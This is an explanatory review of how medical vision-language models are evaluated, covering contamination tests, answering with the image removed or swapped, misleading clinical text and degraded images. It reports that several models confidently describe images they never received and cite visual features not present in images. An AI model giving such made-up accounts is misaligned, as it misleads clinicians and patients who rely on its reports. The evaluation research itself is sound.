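A model can score higher on a collection it never trained on than on collections it did train on, so its score is not a reliable guide to whether the test images were new to it. In *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024) kept an X-ray collection called OpenI out of the training data for their model, CheXagent. Given four possible findings, CheXagent picked the right one 71.0% of the time on OpenI, compared with 68.6% on CheXpert and 56.9% on MIMIC-CXR, two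 collections that were used for training.

Low scores can also have causes other than unfamiliar images. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, even the best method built for NIH-Chest did poorly, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole reason for low scores on that dataset. Han and colleagues attributed the failures on molecule drawings to the labels "active" and "inactive", which carry little meaning without context.

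Bayes' rule shows when a low score is informative:

odds(unfamiliar | low score) = odds(unfamiliar) × P(low score | unfamiliar) / P(low score | familiar)

A near-chance score is stronger evidence that the data were unfamiliar when the task is easy. In an invented example, the data are equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar before the test. On an easy task, a model might score near chance 50% of the time with unfamiliar data and 5% of the time with familiar data. A near-chance score would then raise the probability that the data were unfamiliar from 50% to 91%. On a hard task, those rates might be 95% and 90%, and the probability would rise only to 51%. Telling cancer from normal tissue in a small patch is probably closer to the hard case for general models, given how badly they have done on it.

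The proxy still has some uses. A model that scores near chance has probably not memorised the test answers in a form it can use, so contamination is not a serious concern for the 2023 Camelyon17 scores. A score near chance also shows that the model needs help with the task, whatever the reason. Contamination checks are most worthwhile where scores are high.

### Searching for the test images

Auditors who can run a model themselves can look more directly for signs that it was trained on test data. Xu, Wu and Ryu did this in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (June 2026). They tested five fairly small open models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each: three general models (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision) and two medical ones (CheXagent and MedGemma).

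Xu and colleagues used visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks, in which a model answers written questions about images. They took English test questions from two radiology sets, SLAKE (1,061 questions) and VQA-RAD (451), and from PathVQA (6,719), whose images come from pathology textbooks. They added 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a broader collection. To check whether the test material was new to the models, they tried four methods: a search for near-copies of the test images, a test of question order, a measure of how probable each answer was under the model, and a check on whether the same questions were unusually easy for different models.

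For the image search, they computed an embedding for each test image and found its nearest neighbour among 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. To set the threshold, they measured how close 5,000 randomly chosen figures from that set were to their own nearest neighbours. They flagged a test image if it was closer to its nearest neighbour than 99% of the sampled figures were to theirs.

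SLAKE's test split has 96 images, according to *Free Form Medical Visual Question Answering in Radiology* (2024). The search flagged 19 of them (19.8%) with one image encoder and 4 (4.2%) with a stricter one. Because there are so few images, the 95% interval around 4.2% is wide, from about 2% to 10%.

Xu and colleagues compare SLAKE's 19.8% with a rate of at most 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but the lower figure comes from the stricter encoder. That encoder gives 4.2% for SLAKE and 0.9% for VQA-RAD, while the other gives 19.8% and 4.9%. With either encoder, SLAKE's rate is four to five times VQA-RAD's, a much smaller difference than the one between 19.8% and 0.9%.

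They then looked at all 20 images that either encoder had flagged. In 19 cases the neighbour showed the same view of a different patient, and one case was ambiguous. The models did not consistently assign higher probabilities to correct answers about flagged images than to other correct answers. The search showed that SLAKE's images resemble those in PubMed Central, but it found almost no sign of copies.

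Duplicate detectors tend to mistake different medical images for copies because scans of the same body part look so alike. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tested a common detector that reduces each image to a 64-bit code. It flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection where stricter checks found no duplicates.

The search also left out the datasets that SLAKE's images came from, which were the most obvious place to look. *EHRXQA* (2023) lists them as NIH Chest X-ray, Medical Decathlon and CHAOS, and *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) describes the NIH collection as openly available. A developer who downloaded it could have trained on the same X-rays that appear in SLAKE, and a search of PubMed Central would not reveal this.

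### The ordering test

Public benchmarks come as files, with the questions in a particular order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used this to build a test for text models that does not require the training data:

1. Join the n examples in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text, log p(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).
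2. Shuffle the examples, compute the log-probability again, and repeat this m times.
3. Count the shuffles that are at least as probable as the published order, and call the count c.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + c)/(m + 1). A very small value counts as evidence that the model trained on the file.

If the published order of the questions is arbitrary and the model never trained on it, that order is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it has only a 1% chance of being among the 1% of orders to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, so it will tend to assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones.

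Oren and colleagues checked this by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data to which they had added ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The test detected every set they had added at least ten times, and sometimes one added only twice. It is less reliable for a benchmark that appears once or twice in a huge collection, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model did not train on the benchmark.

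The guarantee against false alarms also holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues could ensure this by shuffling the sets before adding them to the training data. Real benchmarks often group questions by image or source, and a model may assign a higher probability to a text that keeps similar questions together even if it never trained on that text.

Xu and colleagues adapted the test to images by scoring the probability of each correct answer given the image and question, with 10,000 shuffles. As a control they added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. These are the main results of the image search and the ordering test:

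| Benchmark | Images with a very close neighbour (two encoders) | Models flagged by the ordering test |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 19.8%, 4.2% | Qwen2.5-VL |
| VQA-RAD | 4.9%, 0.9% | None |
| PathVQA | Almost none | LLaVA-OneVision, but also BLIP-2 |
| OmniMedVQA | No search | All five, but not BLIP-2 |

Xu and colleagues dismissed the PathVQA result because the control produced it too, and attributed it to the way PathVQA groups questions by source slide. Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE has a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.0135 after correction for the 27 tests in the audit. A second general control, InstructBLIP, was also negative on SLAKE. On OmniMedVQA, four of the five results remain significant after the same correction, but MedGemma's does not. Xu and colleagues recommend treating the public copy of OmniMedVQA as contaminated.

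That advice is sensible, but the ordering test supports it less than it appears to. In Oren and colleagues' version, order matters because the model scores each example after reading the ones before it. Xu and colleagues describe shuffling saved scores for individual examples, without running the model again. Fixed scores have the same sum in any order, so Xu and colleagues must have used some other statistic, which they describe only as "ordering-sensitive". The most likely candidates would respond to any pattern in the order of easy and hard questions, and grouping questions by source could create such a pattern without any contamination.

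The control result is also odd. BLIP-2's p-value on OmniMedVQA was 1.000, meaning nearly every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. If a model's scores were unrelated to the order, a p-value this high should be about as rare as one near zero. BLIP-2's scores may also depend on the order of the file, but in the opposite direction.

Memorization also doesn't easily explain CheXagent's flag. The first paper on CheXagent came out in January 2024, and the paper introducing OmniMedVQA came out in February. CheXagent could have trained on some of the older images that OmniMedVQA reuses, but unless its developers retrained it later, it probably didn't learn the order of the benchmark's questions.

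Xu and colleagues reordered the questions by a code computed from each example's identifier, and the signal disappeared. They acknowledge that this would happen whether the cause was memory or grouping. Researchers also openly train on OmniMedVQA, which is a better reason to avoid using it as a test of unseen data. *MedLVR* (2026) trains on 80% of the dataset's open-access part and tests on the rest, and says that earlier methods followed the same protocol.

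### Two detectors that flagged the control

The remaining detectors use a score called Min-K%++. It measures how probable the model rated each word or word-piece in an answer compared with the alternatives, then averages the lowest 20% of these values. A high average means that even the lowest-rated pieces were relatively probable, which can be a sign of memorisation.

Xu and colleagues compared each model's score on a question with the median of the other models' scores. On SLAKE, about 24% of questions looked suspiciously easy for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, and the two models had the same 25 most suspicious questions. In an earlier draft, they interpreted this as a sign of shared training data.

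Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2. In the enlarged group, about 20% of questions looked suspicious for BLIP-2 and for each of the other two models, and all three had exactly the same top 25. This happened because InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored very low on all of SLAKE, which pulled the median down and made any model with ordinary scores look suspicious on short, predictable answers such as "yes" and "no". Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with no contamination, in which the detector marked 30.7% of questions as suspicious for a clean model.

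A flaw in the comparison caused two very different models to agree on exactly which questions were too easy. Without the control, that agreement would have looked like strong evidence, which makes this the most useful result in the audit for other researchers.

### What "clean" means for VQA-RAD

Published training lists cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' recommendation of VQA-RAD as the comparatively safe choice, although it passed both the image search and the ordering test. *MaD-Mix* (2026) lists VQA-RAD in the public training data for LLaVA-OneVision. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) names VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA among the fine-tuning data for InternVL2.5. For InternVL3, Zhu and colleagues reused the pretraining data from the model's predecessor, including medical data.

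These lists may refer only to the official training questions. Even so, LLaVA-OneVision has probably trained on many of the VQA-RAD test images. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) points out that most of these images also appear in the training split with different questions, and it introduces new splits with separate images for this reason. The audit could not have caught this overlap, because it searched for the images in PubMed Central and checked whether models had memorized the order of the test questions.

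The ordering test also found no significant evidence that CheXagent had seen SLAKE (p = 0.867), even though Chen and colleagues did not hold SLAKE out of its training. CheXagent answered 96.7% of the SLAKE questions correctly, compared with 68.7% on RadRestruct, which they did hold out. Familiarity may not explain all of this 28-point difference, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

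Benchmark images can also enter training data through other datasets. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that a subset of MedTrinity, a training dataset, includes images from SLAKE, VQA-RAD and PathVQA. A developer who leaves out those three benchmarks but uses MedTrinity could therefore still train on their images.

### Closed models

Much less is known about the chatbots that patients and doctors use. The ordering test can't be run on a chatbot that returns only an answer, because it relies on the model's probabilities for text that the auditor supplies. Results from open models don't transfer well, because larger models tend to memorise more, as Oren and colleagues note, and the leading closed models are probably much larger than the ones in the audit. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study called MM-Detect, which included closed models and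 found contamination, but none of its five benchmarks was medical.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model's training data included the images from a given public clinical dataset, whether it included their labels, or whether this affected the model's score. Even when contamination is certain, its effect on the score is hard to predict. Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of conventional network on a popular brain-scan dataset in which 28.8% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training split. Removing those test images changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

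The benchmark still had flaws. Of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also had scans in the training split. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, separated tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy. The networks had no access to those properties, but the result suggests that images from different sources also differed in ways that the networks could exploit. Removing duplicates does not eliminate such shortcuts.

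### Private images, new images and disclosure

The most direct remedy is to test on images that a hospital has never released. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) uses such images alongside public data to compare X-ray models on collections from several countries. However, outsiders can't check unreleased images or their labels. Testing a closed chatbot also usually means sending the images to its developer, so they stay private only if the developer agrees not to keep them or train on them. Some public datasets, such as MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR, require credentials for access. This makes accidental collection from the web less likely, but developers can and do obtain such datasets deliberately.

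Images made after a model's training cutoff give a stronger guarantee, provided that the developer states the cutoff and doesn't update the model in the meantime. They also allow a rough estimate of how much memory contributes. Let A be accuracy, and compare older public images with new ones from the same hospital:

memory effect ≈ (A_old − A_new) for the tested model − (A_old − A_new) for a control model

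The control must be a model whose training data are known to exclude both sets. Suppose the tested model falls from 80% to 70% and the control from 62% to 60%. About two points of the tested model's drop then reflect harder images, and the other eight may come from memorization. This estimate assumes that harder images would hurt both models equally, which is doubtful if one is much better than the other. Once researchers publish new images, the next generation of models may train on them.

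Testing on private or recent images does not establish distribution shift. A model cannot have memorised the answer for a private X-ray taken last week, but it may have trained on many similar X-rays, perhaps from the same hospital. Only information about the training data can show whether it did, so disclosure matters even where private tests exist.

When researchers know the training data, they routinely check it for overlap with the test data. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) compares 13,087 training examples with 8,220 test questions. Only 23 of the test questions were close in wording to a training example, and no images overlapped.

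A list of dataset names would not be enough to tell whether the test images were new to the model. Vangala and colleagues found that one popular brain-scan collection contains 82.9% of another, and that neither public copy includes patient identifiers. To measure shift between hospitals, researchers would need to know which institutions and scanners the training images came from, and ideally which images belong to the same patient. Developers could let an outside auditor look for this information under confidentiality, without publishing the images.

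## Tests that remove the image or reword the question

An X-ray that no model has trained on is a useful test only if the model's answer depends on the image. If the question already points to one answer, the model may need little information from the image. The simplest check is to ask the same question without the image.

### Answers about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures, from chest X-rays to car number plates, without supplying the pictures. They called a response a mirage if it described the missing picture without sign of doubt, and used GPT-5 to sort the responses. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. When asked which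 tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. It often answered "normal", but far more often named a disease, such as heart attack or melanoma. The prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, which can happen in practice when software records an attachment but loses the file. In ordinary chat windows, the models noticed a missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

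Mirages are a clear hazard when an image fails to upload. They are weaker evidence of how a model uses an image it does receive, so Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy.

### Accuracy without the image

They defined a mirage score for each model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

Four leading models of late 2025 averaged 70–80% across six benchmarks, with scores on single benchmarks ranging from 60% to 99%. Scores were at the upper end of that range on the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical cases). The other three benchmarks cover general academic questions and video.

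This ratio makes the problem look bigger than it is, because guessing also earns marks. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 70% with images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level c from both accuracies:

share kept above chance = (accuracy without − c) / (accuracy with − c)

The difference is large in Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, who tested seven fairly small open models on yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks. The table sets their averages beside results from Asadi and colleagues, and assumes that all answers are equally common:

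| Test | Chance | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Seven open models, yes/no questions | 50% | 76.2% | 54.4% | 71% | 17% |

The seven open models have a typical mirage score but lost most of their real skill without the image. Gemini 3 Pro's row also conflicts with a statement in *Mirage* that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. Its accuracy was 37.9% without images, and adding them raised it by 39.9 points. The figures without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues published for a later step, which may reflect separate runs.

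Even after this correction, the leading models kept between a third and two-thirds of their above-chance score on MedXpertQA-MM. Some of that is legitimate, since a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis, but contamination may also contribute. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmarks themselves.

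### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer chest X-ray questions from text patterns alone. They removed the images from 100,000 training questions in ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, and used the text to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the original model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

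The comparison was uneven because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style and the radiologists had not. Still, it shows that ReXVQA's questions and options contain enough clues to produce a better-than-expert score with no X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. The comparison doesn't show that the larger models used the same patterns.

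Benchmark designers often look for such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told to guess. On the general benchmark MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. They suggest that the model has two modes of answering, one of which draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The warning also asked for a best guess and a written reason, so its wording could explain some of the difference. Either way, a designer who checks only with the guessing prompt will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

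### Cleaning the benchmark

Their proposed remedy, B-Clean, has three main steps:

1. Give every candidate model the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on what is left.

For three models, this deleted 74–77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. On MedXpertQA-MM, their scores fell to 41.1% and 52.3%, respectively.

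B-Clean also removes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so the method would remove about half of a flawless benchmark. The remaining questions are those that every model answered incorrectly from the text alone. A model that gives the text any weight is at a disadvantage on them, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

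Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models included in the evaluation. Even those comparisons are uncertain. The ranking changed on two benchmarks, but each change was a swap between two models that scored one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer.

### Microsoft's stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from a Microsoft Research team, had reported similar weaknesses about six months earlier. The team studied six models and six medical benchmarks, though most of their stress tests used cases from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. The first test removed the images. The second removed them from 175 five-option NEJM questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer from the text alone. The table gives accuracy with and without the image for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did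 poorly either way.

| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer without an image, which is what a doctor would want. The other four models scored well above 20% on questions whose text might be only "What is the diagnosis?" The third and fourth tests checked whether the answer options explained these scores.

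Shuffling the answer options cut GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also lost a few points, while o4-mini didn't change. GPT-5's accuracy with images rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Differences of this size are weak evidence in a sample of 175 questions.

Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When Gu and colleagues swapped all four for unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. The original options must therefore have revealed the answer in some cases. The model may have remembered the published case, or it may have inferred the answer from the options themselves. Someone who writes a question about melanoma will tend to choose other dark skin growths as wrong answers, so the option most like the others is a good guess.

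With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. That is 71 points higher than without the image, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 was using the image, although Gu and colleagues put more weight on the shortcuts.

Another test replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". Most models then scored higher, so they apparently ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer rather than using it to abstain.

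In another test, asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 samples lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features not in the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on images made visual claims in 31% to 55% of its responses, depending on the benchmark, even though changing the image did not change the answer. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that the image affected the answer.

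Gu and colleagues also had clinicians rate the benchmarks, and the clinicians judged JAMA mostly solvable from text and VQA-RAD dependent on the image. VQA-RAD can still have a high mirage score, because a yes/no question is easy to guess even when knowing the answer requires the X-ray.

### Why removing the image settles little

The main objection to these removal tests is that a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is provided. A cardiologist might guess "heart attack" from a history of chest pain and still read the electrocardiogram carefully. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

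The drop in accuracy when images are removed can be misleading. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from the Italian state medical exam that called for image interpretation, and replaced each image with a blank one. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 82.8% to 77.2%, GPT-5-mini from 88.0% to 79.5% and Gemini 2.0 from 83.7% to 81.3%. The researchers call GPT-4o the most visually grounded of the four, but they also note that it lost points largely because it refused to answer. A refusal shows that the model noticed the blank image, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reads a real one.

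Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found the same problem with yes/no questions. When they replaced every X-ray with random noise, three models that demonstrably used real X-rays either answered "no" or gave no answer to each question about a finding, so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no".

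The objection also applies to attempts to find mirages inside models. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer mirage-like if two open models gave it in similar words with and without the image. An answer based on a correct reading of an X-ray would also get this label if the models would have guessed the same thing without it. Simple classifiers could partly predict the label from the models' internal activations. The researchers suggest that some mirages come from text patterns and others from a false internal picture, and that cleaning a benchmark's text would not remove the second kind.

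### Swapping the image

A better test gives the model a real image that calls for a different answer. Gu and colleagues did this in their remaining stress test, replacing the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. It is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored the image would have kept its original answers, 83.3% of which were now wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7%. GPT-5 must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder.

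Lotfinia and colleagues ran the most informative version, with 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays and eight open systems. For questions about a finding such as pneumonia, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. One replacement had the same label as the original and the other had the opposite label. They then counted how many of a model's correct answers changed:

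| System | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The difference uses only questions that the model answered under both swaps.)

The same-label swap is an important control because, without it, a model that reacts to any new picture would seem to be reading the X-ray. The difference would be 100 for a model that read every X-ray correctly and zero for one that ignored the image. The first three models clearly use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after a swap that made the opposite answer correct. Mistral's answers changed but did not follow the label, and LLaVA-Med said "yes" every time.

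Accuracy alone would have hidden these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the whole set, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, higher than every model that used the image, because it nearly always answered "yes".

They also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image, more than masking an equal area elsewhere did. It also changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, so an unchanged answer can mean that other parts of the X-ray show the disease.

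A model may still be relying on a shortcut even if its answer changes with the label when the image is swapped. X-rays with opposite labels can also differ in tubes, pacemakers or the direction of the beam, and the swap doesn't show whether the model responded to these or to the disease. More closely matched images would help, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a condition in which the substitute image looks similar but has a different correct answer.

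### Misleading text beside a real X-ray

In a hospital, a model may receive a patient's records along with the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested what happens when the two disagree. They used 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, half normal and half with one of five conditions, and asked eight models whether each was abnormal. They then replaced either the accompanying text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite label, and scored the answers against the original label:

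| Model | Both original | Text replaced | Image replaced | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% | not given here | not given here |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, almost exactly as it would if the model read only the text, since reversing text that is right 83% of the time makes it right 17% of the time. GPT-5 scored 67% from the image alone, so it could partly read the X-rays but still followed the text. This answers the main objection better than any removal test because the model had a real image throughout. An instruction to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. The original MedGemma did better with the text alone (81%) than with the text and image together (76%).

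This evidence is limited because software had extracted the labels from the radiology reports, which gave the original text a built-in advantage over the image. Following an accurate report is also sensible. It becomes dangerous when the report is wrong, out of date or about another patient.

Restrepo and colleagues also gave the models up to five invented reports of earlier exams, such as a brain scan or a knee X-ray, written to suggest the opposite of the current result. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5. The researchers describe the reports as irrelevant, although one was of an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor might reasonably consider.

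In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how text makes a model less responsive to a change in the image. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then swapped the X-ray for another, usually from the same patient. The answer changed in 4.26% of trials when the prompt included the radiology report and in 20.94% when it didn't. Warning the model that the report might be wrong didn't remove the effect, and three other models showed the same pattern.

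Many of these answers should have stayed the same, because the swap changed the question's label in only about a fifth of trials. But with the report present, answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The image still often shifted the model's relative preference for "yes" or "no" without changing the answer.

### Reordering slices and answers

A model's diagnosis can also change when the evidence stays the same. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a cancer that had spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory tests of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The models received each scan as a series of slices and could answer "unsure".

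Khoramfar and colleagues reversed the slices, shuffled them, or swapped the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses. The table shows how often the answer changed, first for scans with a contrast agent and then for T2 scans, which highlight fluid:

| Model | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Diagnosis names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6%, 14.4% | 11.1%, 11.1% | 5.6%, 11.1% |
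| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1%, 21.1% | 3.3%, 16.7% | 6.7%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8%, 16.7% | 11.1%, 27.8% | 14.4%, 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9%, 48.9% | 19.3%, 57.8% | 59.1%, 67.8% |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, was by far the least stable. Swapping two names in a sentence changed its answer for most patients. Shuffling the slices is a less pure test because it breaks up the tumour's three-dimensional shape, but reversing them keeps neighbouring slices together.

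Reordering slices sometimes corrected a model's answers. For GPT-5.4 on T2 scans, 83% of the answers that changed went from wrong to right. Its original accuracy on these scans was only 52.2%, so many of its answers were probably borderline, and a small change to the input could flip them.

Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, so the right answer was "unsure". On the contrast scans, MedGemma still named a tumour type for 76.1% of patients, Gemini for 58.9% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%.

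### How text can hide a change of hospital

These results matter for tests of distribution shift because a score that hardly depends on the image can't reveal much about a change in the image. Suppose a model answers a share t of questions from the text and the rest from the image. Its accuracy is

A = t × A_text + (1 − t) × A_image

If the text works equally well at both hospitals, the shift gap is

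shift gap = (1 − t) × fall in A_image

A model might answer three-quarters of the questions from the text and the rest from the image, with 75% accuracy either way. If its accuracy on the image-based questions fell by 20 points at a new hospital, its overall accuracy would fall by only 5 points, from 75% to 70%. A study would need about 1,250 independent images from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting that 5-point drop, compared with about 85 for a 20-point drop. A small study would probably miss the 5-point drop and report that the model was robust.

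Real models don't divide questions so neatly, but Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' result suggests a similar effect. When they added the report, MedGemma's answers became about a fifth as sensitive to a swapped X-ray. They did not compare hospitals, so the size of the effect in a real shift test is unknown. Text can also create a misleading accuracy gap between hospitals. Because hospitals write their reports differently, a model that relies on the text may lose accuracy at a new hospital even if it reads the images equally well.

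The early tests by Han and colleagues largely avoid this problem. The researchers asked the same question about every image in a dataset, so a model that ignored the image would have a balanced accuracy at chance. On benchmarks with a different question for each image, such a model could score above chance by using clues in the questions.

A shift test can ask the same question about ill and healthy patients at every hospital and report balanced accuracy for each hospital. If the model will work with reports in practice, researchers can run the test with and without them, and swap some of the images to see whether the answers change to match. They should also list the possible diagnoses in more than one order, since the order alone can change a model's answer.

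## Tests that degrade the image

Degrading an image is a milder test than swapping in another patient's X-ray, which changes the medical evidence. The picture gets worse, but the patient, the question and the correct answer stay the same. Researchers can degrade the images in any labelled collection, which is much cheaper than obtaining images from another hospital.

### How researchers simulate poor images

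*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to damage images in 40 ways. Twelve of these, including random noise, blur, JPEG compression and rotation, can affect any picture. The other 28 imitate faults of particular types of scan. For example, metal in a patient's body causes streaks across a CT image, and movement during an MRI scan can leave faint displaced copies of the anatomy (ghosting). For tissue slides, the programs alter the stain's colour, which is probably the closest of these to a real difference between hospitals.

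Cui and colleagues set the severity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the original image x and the damaged copy z:

SSIM(x, z) = (2μₓμ_z + C₁)(2σₓ_z + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μ_z² + C₁)(σₓ² + σ_z² + C₂))

Here μ is mean brightness, σ² is variance, σₓ_z is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. For each kind of damage, a program searches for the setting that brings the score into one of five bands, from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the harshest.

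Two images with the same SSIM score can differ greatly in how much a doctor can still see. A slight rotation lowers an X-ray's score but leaves every finding visible, while a small smudge over a tiny tumour barely changes the score. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) instead used severity levels set by three radiologists. At the mild level, the signs needed for diagnosis were intact, and at the severe level, diagnosis was difficult but still possible. The radiologists also removed about 8.3% of the image-question pairs because the damage had hidden the answer or the text revealed it.

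### Gemini's large loss

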